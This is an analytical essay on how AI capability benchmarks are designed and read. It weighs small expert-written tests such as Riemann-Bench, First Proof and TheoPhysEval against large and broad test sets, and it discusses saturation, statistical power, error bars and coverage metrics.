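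First Proof provides more information per problem because its contributors write down, before the test, what is new in their proof and how hard they think it is. Richard Schwartz submitted a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that he had recently settled after about four years of occasional work. He predicted that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could solve the variant fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't might need years. Three of the four systems solved it, all by adapting his published proof, and several of the solutions copied its terms and labels without citing it. Schwartz's statement lets readers see that the systems were skilled at finding and adapting a proof, whereas the result alone would have suggested that they could invent one.

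The statements also show that the time a person needs for a problem is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. Larry Guth spent about a third of his working time for two weeks on his problem in metric geometry, and no system made substantial progress on it. A problem about random processes took a group of specialists four to five weeks, but one system solved it in a new way that impressed the referees. 王 (2026), in the Chinese news report *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉*, reports that Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, said the unsolved problems were not necessarily harder and might just be further from published work.

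Such detail is an advantage of small tests only if people can read the problems and the attempts. Riemann-Bench is private, so outsiders can study little more than the examples Surge chooses to release.

### How the Riemann-Bench scores changed

The launch scores depended heavily on the test conditions. Surge AI's *How we designed Riemann-bench* notes that an earlier version of the article reported lower scores, from runs limited to one hour per problem. Surge then removed the limit and reran the models in periods when their performance was more stable. All frontier models still scored below 45%, compared with "below 10%" at launch. The research paper calls the agents "unconstrained" and doesn't mention the one-hour limit. A version of the paper that cites sources from June 2026 still reports the launch scores.

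Several models appear both in the paper and on two later leaderboards from Garre and colleagues, so comparing their scores shows how much results changed for the same model.

| Model | Launch, April 2026 | Leaderboard dated 27 May | Leaderboard from about early autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 32% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 22.4% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 15.2% | 33.6% |
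| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 10.4% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3% | 4.8% | 8% |

GPT-5.2 was joint last at launch, but by May it was ahead of every other model in the table. The time limit may have hurt it more than the others, or its reasoning setting may have changed. The paper gives no setting, while the leaderboard lists it at "xHigh". Surge changed the time limit and the testing periods together, so nobody outside the company can say how much each change mattered.

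The launch conditions had therefore both lowered scores and hidden differences between models. At launch, seven models scored within 4 points of one another, which looked like stagnation. In May, the five models in the table were spread over 27 points. Most of the apparent progress that spring also came from the change in conditions. The best launch score was 6%, and GPT-5.5 scored 41.6% in May, but the older GPT-5.2 had already scored 32% under the new conditions, only about 10 points lower.

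Later models made real gains. On the autumn leaderboard, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 74.4%, GPT-6 Astra 72%, Claude Opus 5.5 69.6%, Claude Opus 5 68% and GPT-5.6 Terra 66.4%. The page prints a "1" beside every model, including the last one at 4.8%, so the "1" is a display fault and not a ranking.

The scores have since risen again. On Surge AI's *Benchmarks* page, in a version from late October 2026 or after, GPT-5.6 Sol has 83.2%, GPT-6 Astra 81.6%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon 80% each. The three models on both lists gained between 8.8 and 10.4 points, and Surge gives no reason. All scores on both lists are multiples of 0.8, which is what five attempts at each of 25 problems would produce. With so few attempts, luck might move one model's score by 9 points, but it is unlikely to move three that far in the same direction. Surge may have changed the tools, the grader or the problems.

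This history supports the claim that hard problems provide headroom, but only for a while. The gap between the top score and 100% shrank from 94 points to 17 in roughly seven months, and part of the original gap was never real. Surge itself expected the test to saturate as GSM8K had. The top scores are close together again, with 4 points, or five attempts out of 125, between the first and fifth models. That difference is far too small to rank the models reliably on a 25-problem test.

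Surge also hoped that solving Riemann-Bench would bring mathematicians closer to the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude have since proved the hypothesis, and AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* news feed lists their computer-checked proof. Yet no model has a perfect score on the benchmark's 25 problems. These results are hard to compare, because working on a proof with a mathematician is very different from attempting a benchmark. The remaining failures may also come from faulty problems as well as hard ones, and only Surge can check because the test is private.

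### Fifty hard problems and almost no headroom

*TheoPhysEval*, a physics test from October 2026, shows that problems that are hard for people don't necessarily leave models room to improve. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for the hardest problems they could think of in their fields. Each problem had to relate to current research and have an unpublished answer that was easy to verify but hard to guess. The 50 problems range from fluid flow to quantum gravity, and a world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less.

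Many contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it enough that the published answer no longer helped. One problem is based on a paper about black holes in five-dimensional spacetime, but solving it requires calculating a related quantity in four dimensions. A solver has to find the paper, adapt its equations, and write a program that handles the points where they break down. One of the paper's authors took about a day to solve the problem.

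GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash 34, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 27 and GLM 5.3 21. Without web access, Astra and Opus both solved 46. The test separates strong models from weaker ones, but the top score can hardly go higher. 49 may already be the highest achievable score, because no model solved the problem that Astra missed, and Chandra and colleagues admit that its solution depends partly on a play on the terms in the question.

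These are single runs, which Chandra and colleagues chose to save time and money. A full run of Astra cost $116, so a few repeats would have been affordable for at least that model. Some problems also depend on one another. GLM did worse with web access than without it, largely because a sign error early in a linked set of problems made the later answers wrong. A score out of 50 therefore provides less evidence than 50 independent problems would.

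Astra at first seemed to have failed several more problems, but the experts rechecked their own solutions, found subtle errors, and confirmed that the model was right. Each solution had a single author, and a check by two independent solvers would evidently have made the solutions more reliable. Comparing them with the model's answers did, though, lead the experts to the errors with almost no extra effort.

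This test began with much less headroom than Riemann-Bench and First Proof, partly because Chandra and colleagues kept problems that models could solve. They wanted to represent the calculations physicists face, and they say they could have lowered the scores by writing more problems like the one that no model solved. First Proof's organisers, by contrast, first tried their June candidates on several leading models, which solved none of the ten that made the final list. In *First Proof, Second Proof*, Gilbert, who wrote one of about 20 candidates, describes checking whether a model had already "broken" each problem. Surge also removed problems that its checkers found too easy.

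Scores are low at launch partly because designers discard problems that current models can solve. This leaves room for scores to rise, but the benchmark then measures performance only on the problems that remain. Scores on a fair sample of expert work are easier to interpret, though the best models may already be near the top.

### Is the supply of suitable problems running out?

The case for small, hard tests depends on people being able to keep writing them. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, doubt that they can. A good problem must be too hard for the best models, but a person must still be able to write it, solve it and check the answer. As models improve, fewer problems meet these conditions.

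Marro and colleagues call the end point the "post-comprehension regime". It begins when existing methods can no longer measure significant progress because people can't reliably write questions at the frontier, can't verify the reference answers, can't judge a whole solution, or can't tell a hard question from an ambiguous one.

Marro and colleagues say that each generation of tests saturates faster than the last. Their historical evidence comes from mathematics, where the later tests show this but the first two don't. Models took about three years to pass 90% on GSM8K and more than three years to reach almost perfect scores on MATH. But Grok-3 scored 93.3% on the 2025 AIME as soon as the problems came out. On FrontierMath, released in November 2024, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 31.3% on the hardest tier by December 2025. AI Catalog, repeating a report from The Decoder, gives Claude Fable 5 a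 score of 88% on that tier.

First Proof's results point the same way. In February, public models produced confident proofs for all ten questions, but only two were correct, according to The Sociable. Everyone who tried the questions solved at least six between them. In June, seven of the ten had an acceptable solution from at least one system, and by October all ten did, according to First Proof (2026). ProofCouncil, which combines several models, solved nine in October, and GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own. The organisers had raised the limit on the length of the human proof from five pages to eight and then twelve. Each round used ten different problems, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but allowing longer proofs did not leave the systems more room to improve. The October test could still separate weaker systems from stronger ones, since the only entrant built on an open-weight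 model, which anyone can download, solved none of the problems.

Test writers need results that are new, short and solvable by a person, and models are now searching for these too. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% covered special cases. One step in Gilbert's problem had stopped models, but she came to expect that they would overcome it because of the progress in combinatorics during the few months between writing and testing.

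These examples probably overstate the shortage, because both projects ask for problems that researchers can spare. Chandra and colleagues told contributors to publish important results instead of submitting them, and First Proof accepts only short proofs. Mathematicians willing to withhold their best work might still supply problems that the leading models can't solve, though few have a reason to withhold it.

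The argument is also weaker outside mathematics and theoretical physics. Surge's DAYJOB: Tax has 50 assignments built on 1,789 files, and the best model passes 10.8% of its attempts. Accountants made the assignments difficult without new theory, by requiring models to search client records and notice what the client has missed. The score is low partly because a model has to meet 95% of the grading criteria to pass. Even so, professionals can evidently still set work that models fail and people can grade.

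TheoPhysEval offers mixed evidence on whether people can still verify models' answers. The experts made mistakes that a model avoided, an early sign of the trouble that Marro and colleagues predict. But the experts could recognise those mistakes when the disagreement with the model led them to look again. Checking one doubtful step is often much easier than producing or judging a whole solution.

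Marro and colleagues base their method on that difference. Models write questions and answer them, and other models look for specific errors in the answers. A panel of models judges each objection, and people decide only when the panel is split. A question is dropped if an objection to its author's own answer is upheld. In a trial with eight models on mathematics, the scores were stable and agreed well with those from ordinary benchmarks. The method reduces the need for experts who can solve every problem, but "correct" now means only that no critic has proved an error, so a mistake that all the models share would go unnoticed.

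## The case for many problems: separating models that are close

Experts can make sure that every problem in a small test is correct and difficult, but a model's score still depends on which problems they happened to write. With 25 problems, the resulting error can hide a real gap of several points, and the leading models are often only a few points apart. The strongest statistical argument for having many problems is that repeated runs on the same problems can't remove this error.

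### Why more runs don't replace more problems

If a model attempts each of n problems k times, the variance of its average score is

Var = (B + W/k) / n.

B is the variance between problems, which is large when the model's chance of success differs greatly from one problem to the next. W is the average variance within a problem, which is large when the model often succeeds on one run and fails on another. A problem the model solves with probability q contributes q(1 − q) to W. Extra runs per problem shrink only the W term, while extra problems shrink both terms.

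If a model always solves 5 of the 25 problems on a test and never solves the other 20, W is zero because no result changes between runs, and B is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The standard error is √(0.16 / 25) = 0.08, or 8 percentage points, whether the test is run once or a thousand times. If the model instead had a 20% chance of solving each problem, B would be zero and W would be 0.16. The standard error would again be 8 points after one run, but a hundred runs would cut it to 0.8 points.

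Real tests lie between these extremes. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 publication from NIST, the US standards institute, compares two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One set has word problems about small tables of data, and the other asks whether an argument is logically valid. The models were more consistent from run to run on the table questions, but their success varied more from question to question. Extra runs would therefore help more with the logic set, and extra questions would help more with the table set.

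Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks its words, can reduce W, but Miller warns that this can move the variance into B, where repeated runs can't reduce it. Suppose a model's success rates on true-or-false questions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that B is 1/12. At a temperature of zero it always gives its likelier answer, so each question is either always right or always wrong, and B triples to 1/4. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a similar shift on the programming test CRUXEval. Most of the noise came from differences between runs at a temperature of 0.8 and from the choice of questions at 0.2, but the total was about the same.

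### These problems, or problems like them

Defenders of small tests can reply that the 8 points don't matter if the claim is only about those exact 25 problems. The model solves 5 of them every time, so its score on this test is 20% with no uncertainty. NIST calls this benchmark accuracy, and calls the expected score on the wider universe of similar questions generalized accuracy. The uncertainty in benchmark accuracy depends only on the W term, while the uncertainty in generalized accuracy depends on both terms. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

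Some evaluators deliberately measure only a model's accuracy on a fixed bank of questions. FAQ, the method in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026), does this without assuming that the questions were drawn at random. Wang thinks measuring only this accuracy is appropriate when the goal is to master a known list, as with a driving test whose questions are public, or when the problems matter for their own sake, as important open problems do. Otherwise, people want to know the model's underlying ability. Wang criticises the makers of Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for publishing confidence intervals that include only the noise between runs.

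The reply is sound, but people buy models for work other than the 25 private problems of Riemann-Bench. A proof of a famous open problem would be impressive on its own, but Wang points out that a model will almost certainly fail such a problem, and an evaluator learns almost nothing from an expected failure. Once several models can solve some of the problems in a hard set, the usual statistics apply to that set again.

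However, adding problems doesn't remove the bias that comes from discarding the ones current models can solve. A test ten times as large, built the same way, would have a smaller standard error but the same bias.

### Comparing two models problem by problem

A paired comparison removes part of the error from the choice of problems. For each problem, the evaluator subtracts one model's result from the other's and then calculates the standard error of the average difference. In terms of the two models' results, the variance of that difference is

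Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B),

where the covariance, Cov, is large when the models tend to succeed on the same problems.

Suppose a second model always solves the same 5 problems as the first and 4 others, so it leads by 36% to 20%. If the evaluator treats the scores as unrelated, the 16-point gap has a standard error of 12.5 points. The paired calculation gives 7.3 points, because the models differ on only 4 of the 25 problems. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends this approach to several models at once, using a form of analysis of variance that matches the paired test when there are only two models.

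Miller also gives a formula for planning a paired comparison. To detect a true gap of δ with a probability of 80%, a test needs about

n = 2.80² × (D + W₁/k + W₂/k) / δ²

problems. D is the variance between problems in the difference between the models' success rates, and W₁ and W₂ are the two models' average variances within a problem. In Miller's example, the success rates of each model are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. Detecting a 3-point gap then takes 969 problems, even with no noise between runs. That figure contains an arithmetic slip, because a correlation of 0.5 makes D equal to 1/12 and not 1/9, and the correct answer is about 727. But with a single run per problem, the number rises to about 3,600.

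With the corrected value, the formula gives the smallest gap that tests of different sizes can detect 80% of the time.

| Problems | 1 run each | 10 runs each | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 36.2 points | 19.1 points | 16.2 points |
| 100 | 18.1 points | 9.6 points | 8.1 points |
| 500 | 8.1 points | 4.3 points | 3.6 points |
| 1,000 | 5.7 points | 3.0 points | 2.6 points |

With 1,000 runs per model, an evaluator could detect a gap of 17.0 points using 25 problems, 9.6 using 100, and 5.7 using 1,000. Spreading the same number of runs over more problems therefore makes smaller gaps detectable, and is the better choice if the extra problems take no effort to write. Harder problems also help, since they can widen the gap between models. But even if one problem of the ideal difficulty can replace six or seven easy ones, as in the earlier example of 820 problems against 124, 25 such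 problems match only about 165 easy ones.

The table may overstate the smallest gap a test can detect between closely related models. Wang measured both kinds of noise across more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that, in paired comparisons, the noise between runs is usually larger. On MATH-500, the standard error from the choice of problems was typically less than half the error from differences between runs, which roughly agrees with Miller's assumptions. For two models trained from the same starting model and tested on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the ratio was about a sixth. If that ratio also held on a test of 25 problems, unlimited runs could detect a gap of about 5 points instead of 16.

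Wang's figures for HumanEval, which has 164 exercises, show the combined effect of the two remedies. If the evaluator uses one run and ignores the pairing, two models that score around 50% must differ by about 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant. Either pairing the results or averaging many runs reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. These thresholds are lower than those in the table partly because they only require the observed gap to be significant, not an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

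A developer can therefore learn a lot by running a small test many times on two versions of one model. Repeated runs may help less when a buyer is choosing between models from different companies, because those models may succeed on different problems.

### Error bars below a few hundred problems

The usual 95% interval assumes that the average score follows a bell curve. The central limit theorem makes this nearly true for large tests but does not guarantee it for small ones. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 tests of between 3 and 100 problems, each with a known true accuracy. At 100 problems, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and it did so less often on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the results, also contained the true accuracy less than 95% of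 the time.

A shortfall of 2.5 points is tolerable for many purposes. The method fails more seriously near 0% and 100%, where scores on very hard or saturated tests fall. If a model solves 2 problems out of 25, the usual interval runs from −3% to 19%, though no score can be below zero. The Wilson interval, an old alternative that standard software can calculate, runs from 2% to 25%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. Their main simulation gives the Bayesian method an advantage, because the simulation draws true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes, but the method generally still performed well when they tried other distributions.

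The bell curve can also make an uncertain lead look significant. In the example above, the second model's 16-point lead is 2.2 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.03 on the usual test. But the lead comes from only 4 problems. If the two models were equally good, each of those problems would be like a coin toss, and all 4 would favour the same model one time in eight. By this exact count, known as the sign test, the lead would be significant only if the second model solved 6 extra problems without failing any that the first one solves, a 24-point lead on a 25-problem test.

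Bowyer and colleagues give no exact size at which the usual method becomes safe, because that size depends on the data. Wang is less strict and accepts the bell curve above about 100 problems. Better intervals describe a small test's uncertainty more accurately, but they don't make the test more precise, and an accurate interval on 25 problems is wide.

Many large benchmarks are also made up of small ones. When Bowyer and colleagues wrote their paper, FrontierMath had around 300 problems in 23 categories, some of which had fewer than three problems. A claim that one model is better at a particular branch of mathematics may therefore depend on only a few problems.

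### When a thousand problems count as a hundred

The argument for many problems depends on the problems being independent, but questions in a large test can be far from independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage is likely to miss several of its questions, and Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error. The test therefore measures a model's overall score about as precisely as 1,030 independent questions would.

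When problems share a source, a common correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of problems from each source and ρ is the correlation between results on problems from the same source. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect with a small open model on GSM-Symbolic, which produces many variants of each school word problem from a template. Scores on 100 problems typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw to the next when each problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when there were ten variants from each of 10 templates. A designer could therefore enlarge a small test by generating variants of its problems and hardly improve its precision.

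The loss is much smaller when the problems from one source have less in common. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from 12 software repositories, and Qiu estimates that 40 tasks from two of them are about as informative as 26 drawn at random from the whole benchmark. Public results from a few earlier submissions were enough to predict this, so an evaluator can often find out in advance whether more problems from the same sources are worth adding.

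Adding problems also can't correct a biased grader. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, studied tests in which an AI judge marks each answer from 0 to 5. Some judges consistently favour some models, and adding questions doesn't average out this preference. On MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, no number of questions marked by one judge could reach the usual standard of reliability. Asking the judge to choose between two answers removed most of the problem, although judges then tended to favour whichever answer came first. Tests with a single exact answer avoid judge bias, and so do programming tests that run the model's code.

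### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues, whose study of 60 benchmarks appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, looked for properties that go together with saturation. Their saturation index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. On a test of n problems, it takes three steps:

SE = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the five models tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap between their scores grows relative to the error. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high at 0.7 or above and very high at 0.9 or above. The top five scores ranged from 98.2% to 99.2% on MATH-500, for an index of 0.92, and spanned 11.4 points on Humanity's Last Exam, for an index of 0.22.

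The formula has no term for a benchmark's ceiling, so it can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. LiveBench, a regularly updated test, has an index of 0.99 although its best models scored only about 79%. It is therefore described as stagnating in the appendix but is still counted among the saturated benchmarks.

To choose the benchmarks, the team reviewed 61 reports from major developers, which together named 190 benchmarks. They kept text-only tests that appeared in at least five reports and had current leaderboards, then added others to cover missing types. Of the 29 saturated benchmarks in the final 60, 14 were in the very high band.

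The share of benchmarks that were saturated rose from 42.9% of those less than two years old to 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant on its own. The team then fitted a regression that predicted the index from nine kinds of property, including age, size, language, answer format and known faults. It accounted for about 88% of the variation, and age and size had the most consistent effects. The close fit is less impressive than it sounds, because a regression with this many predictors can match 60 cases well and still predict new ones badly.

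Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually optimise their models for a familiar test. That would explain the link between age and saturation, but an old test was also written for weaker models, so it would saturate eventually even if no developer optimised for it. Citation count, a rough measure of popularity, had no significant link with saturation once age was adjusted for.

Several popular remedies for saturation made no clear difference. Tests with open-ended answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice tests, and tests built from templates did not differ significantly from the rest. Multilingual tests looked more durable than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

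### How much of the link with size is arithmetic

Larger tests had lower saturation, but this is less direct evidence for using many problems than it seems. The saturation index is calculated partly from the number of problems, so some link would appear even if size had no effect on the scores. If the top score is 92% and the fifth is 88%, the index is 0.82 for a test of 500 problems and 0.41 for one of 10,000, so only the smaller test is labelled "high".

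The same thing happens with real scores. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, and its index would rise from 0.22 to 0.51 if it had the same scores with only 500. The index for MATH-500 would fall from 0.92 to 0.82 if it had the same scores with 2,500 questions. The two indexes would still differ widely if the tests were the same size, so the gaps between models matter more than size in this comparison, but size has a substantial effect.

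Akhtar and colleagues recalculated the index without the size term. The new ranking of benchmarks had a correlation of 0.88 with the original, so the gaps between scores account for most of the order. Without the size term, the formula treats every test as if it had one problem, which makes the error enormous and pushes almost every index close to 1. The share of benchmarks that stayed in the same saturation band is therefore not informative. It was 23.3%, or 14 of 60, which matches the number that were already in the top band.

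A correlation of 0.88 doesn't settle the question, because the link with size could lie in the part of the ranking that changed. Repeating the regression with the size term removed would directly test whether size still predicts saturation, but neither the main text nor the regression appendix reports this. How much of the link is arithmetic is therefore unknown, and it could be most of it.

This weakens the study as evidence but not the case for many problems. The index falls as tests get larger because a given gap between scores is more convincing on a larger test. That follows from the formula for the standard error, regardless of what happens on leaderboards. The study can't yet show that large tests stay useful for longer by keeping the top models' scores further apart.

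### Private tests and expert authors

Akhtar and colleagues also reject the hypothesis that public tests saturate faster than private ones, and they sensibly advise designers not to rely on secrecy alone. But their sample had only 4 private benchmarks and 56 public ones. About half of all the benchmarks were saturated, so we would expect about two of the four private ones to be saturated if privacy made no difference, and about one if it halved the risk. No analysis could reliably tell those cases apart, so the result is weak evidence on whether keeping a test like Riemann-Bench private delays its saturation.

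The result on expert authors is more encouraging for designers of small tests. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, and some, including the puzzle test ARC-AGI, still separated the top models after years of use. But the benchmarks written by experts, crowds of paid workers and computer programs differed significantly in age, and the fully synthetic ones were too new to judge, so the advantage of expert writing is plausible but tentative. It also doesn't depend on keeping a test small, since a designer who can pay for enough expert time could have many expert-written problems.

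## The case for wide coverage: what a narrow test leaves out

A test with enough problems can rank models precisely on one narrow skill, but people usually want to infer a broader ability from the score, such as competence in science. More problems testing the same skill can't support that inference.

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, in *The Flaw of Averages* (2025), imagine a model that answers 90% of microbiology questions correctly but only 50% of plant biology questions. A generalist that gets 80% in both subjects would lose to this specialist, 80% to 82%, on a biology test that is four-fifths microbiology. If the test were split equally, the specialist's score would fall to 70% and the generalist would lead. Adding questions in the same four-to-one ratio would shrink the error bars around the specialist's lead, but a botanist who relied on the overall score would still choose the model that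 is worse at plant biology.

### Coverage measured against textbooks

Checking whether a test covers a subject requires a list of what the subject contains. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) takes its list from textbooks. Its system, FLAME, treats each chapter as a competency. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes difficult multiple-choice questions on the chapter, and Claude Opus 4.6 checks them. Gemini first builds a chain of reasoning steps from ideas in the chapter, then writes a question whose solution follows the chain, so Claude can go through the steps instead of solving the problem from scratch.

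For $515, FLAME produced 1,854 questions on machine learning, corporate finance and personal finance from 84 chapters of five books. Experts who solved a random sample found 3 wrong reference answers among 100 machine-learning questions and none among 102 finance questions.

To measure coverage, the team took the share q of a test's questions that fell under each of N competencies and calculated

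coverage = −Σ q log q / log N.

The result is 0 if every question concerns the same competency and 1 if the questions are spread evenly. Difficulty is the error rate of the best model, and separability is the average distance between the models' accuracies and their mean. The team gave 12 models the FLAME questions and the machine-learning questions from two existing benchmarks.

| Machine-learning questions | Number | Coverage | Difficulty | Separability |
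|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 21 | 0.68 | 76% | 5.6 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 85 | 0.81 | 20% | 6.7 points |
| FLAME | 970 | 0.98 | 28% | 10.8 points |

FLAME's high coverage score was almost guaranteed, because the system wrote questions chapter by chapter and the team then measured coverage on a list made from the same chapters. Size also limits the score of a 21-question set, which could reach at most 0.78 on a list of 50 competencies even if every question tested a different one. The comparison is still a fair warning to anyone who treats a score on Humanity's Last Exam as evidence about machine learning, since that evidence comes from 21 questions, with few or none on several areas.

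The separability figures don't establish that FLAME is better at telling strong models apart. If 12 equally able models each had a 15% chance of answering any of 21 questions correctly, luck alone would produce a separability of about 6 points, so the figure for Humanity's Last Exam could be entirely noise. FLAME's separability of 10.8 points is far more than luck would produce on 970 questions, but the 12 models range from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to GPT-5.4, so much of the spread may be between small models and large ones. Two of the three frontier models in the study also wrote and checked the questions, which might have raised or lowered their scores. In personal finance, an older question set, FinanceMath, had higher separability than FLAME, at 7.7 points against 5.9.

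The more useful result from FLAME is its profile of each model. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 performed similarly on recommender systems but very differently on online and sequential learning, where a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 came last despite doing well in most areas. Islam and colleagues also found that model rankings on single competencies often differed from the overall ranking, and they treat these differences as information that the average hides. Some of the differences must be due to chance, because with 970 questions over several dozen chapters, a competency has perhaps 20 questions, and a score on 20 questions has a standard error of about 10 points.

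### How evenly a model performs within a test

Uzunoğlu and colleagues look for imbalance without an outside list. They sort a benchmark's questions into clusters on which a model spreads its probability over possible words in a similar way, and then calculate how evenly the model performs across the clusters. For a cluster with a share w of the questions and an accuracy of a, the calculation is

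K = exp(−((a − μ) / b)²)

p = wK / Σ wK

Harmony = −Σ p log p / log k,

where μ is the overall accuracy, k is the number of clusters, and b is a scale based on how far apart the clusters' accuracies typically are. Harmony is close to 1 when the clusters have similar sizes and none has an unusual accuracy. It falls when one cluster dominates. Three clusters with equal accuracy but 80%, 10% and 10% of the questions have a Harmony of 0.58.

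The study covered 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 open models from five families. In ARC-Easy, a school science test, questions on biology far outnumber those on geography, physics, chemistry and environmental science, so a model that is good at biology can outscore one with a better grasp of science as a whole.

Harmony is better at detecting lopsided question counts than large gaps in ability. Because b grows with the spread of the accuracies, three clusters of equal size at 90%, 70% and 50% get 0.98, and so do three at 72%, 70% and 68%. The imaginary model with 90% in microbiology and 50% in plant biology gets a perfect 1 if the two clusters are the same size, because both accuracies are equally far from the average. Harmony also doesn't account for missing subjects, so a test with only algebra questions could have a high value.

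To test whether imbalance distorts scores, Uzunoğlu and colleagues removed questions that were too similar to others. Accuracy barely changed on benchmarks with high Harmony and changed significantly on those with low Harmony. But they also removed far more questions from the low-Harmony benchmarks, up to half compared with as little as 5%, so a larger change was to be expected. Two OLMo 2 models provide stronger evidence. Later in training, their Harmony rose steadily while their average accuracy hardly moved, which suggests that the average did not reflect a change in where the models were competent. None of the 36 models is at the frontier, so the study shows how an average can be misleading but not how often this happens with frontier models.

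### Follow-up questions within a subject

A model may answer an opening question in every subject and then fail when someone asks for details. *DepthCharge* tests this by building each new question on a concept that the model itself mentioned. It asks 30 questions at each level, starting with common knowledge and moving through textbook facts to professional ones. It finds the reference facts in outside sources, and another model checks the answers. If A(i) is the accuracy at level i, the share of lines of questioning that survive to level d is

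S(d) = A(1) × A(2) × … × A(d).

Testing stops once S falls below 20%, and the sum of S over the levels is the model's expected valid depth. Across five anonymous models and four subjects, this depth ranged from 3.45 to 7.55, while overall accuracy ranged only from 73% to 87%. Multiplication accounts for most of the wider range. A model with a constant accuracy of 73% would have a depth of about 2.3, and one with a constant accuracy of 87% about 5.4.

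The paper's claim that depth is a separate ability rests on the rankings of four of these models.

| Model | MMLU and GPQA | HumanEval | MedQA (medical exam questions) | Average depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 1st | 1st | 1st (6.08) |
| B | 2nd | 3rd | 2nd | 4th (5.00) |
| C | 3rd | 4th | 4th | 3rd (5.31) |
| D | 4th | 2nd | 3rd | 2nd (5.81) |

Four models are too few to support a conclusion this general. They can be ranked in only 24 ways, so even a perfect match between two rankings would arise by chance one time in 24. The depth ranking has a correlation of 0.2 with the MMLU ranking, but 0.8 with the ranking on HumanEval, which has no follow-up questions. The correlation between MMLU and HumanEval is 0.4, lower than that between depth and HumanEval. The disagreement between depth and MMLU is therefore no more surprising than the disagreement among the ordinary tests.

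The main reversal, in which D overtakes B, also depends on one subject. In constitutional law, D's depth was 6.94 and B's was 4.16. Without law, D averages 5.43 and B averages 5.28. That gap is too small to rank them, since the paper estimates a standard error of 0.3 for one of its depth scores.

That dependence weakens the claim about depth, but it is good evidence for covering more than one subject. B was slightly ahead of D in medicine but far behind in law. A led medicine by more than 2 levels but came third in quantum computing and ancient Rome. Someone who had tested only medicine would have badly overestimated A's general lead.

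### The demands a problem makes

A subject label is a crude guide to what a problem requires. A question labelled "reasoning" may depend on an obscure fact, and a physics question may mostly need careful reading. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) therefore describes each problem by its demands on 18 scales, nearly all from 0 to 5, such as logical reasoning, attention, social understanding and knowledge of the formal sciences. GPT-4o rated more than 16,000 problems from 20 benchmarks using written criteria, and its ratings agreed well with a human panel's on a sample.

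A model's ability on one scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only problems on which no other demand is higher. This resembles item response theory, except that the difficulty comes from the written criteria rather than from other models' results. A model's profile therefore stays the same when researchers add new models to the comparison.

The profiles help explain conflicting results. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary from one of the institutions involved, the same model can score above 90% on one reasoning benchmark and below 15% on a more demanding one. Two researchers who each used a different one of these benchmarks could reach opposite conclusions about whether the model can reason.

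If the scales capture what matters, they should also predict success on unfamiliar problems. For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor on the problems' demand ratings and the model's results. The predictor's score was the chance that it would give a random problem the model solved a higher probability of success than a random one the model failed, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.84 on new problems from familiar benchmarks, 0.81 on kinds of task absent from the training data, and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. Microsoft advertises about 88% accuracy on new tasks, but that figure seems to be GPT-4o's score of 0.881 on familiar benchmarks, which doesn't measure accuracy or cover new tasks.

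A much simpler predictor, using only GPT-4o's rating of each problem's difficulty from 1 to 5, did surprisingly well, reaching 0.73 on familiar benchmarks and 0.70 on new ones. The detailed ratings added 0.11 on familiar benchmarks but only 0.05 on new ones, where a buyer most needs the help. Just six of the detailed ratings reached 0.74 on new benchmarks, nearly matching the full set, although the most useful ratings differed between model families.

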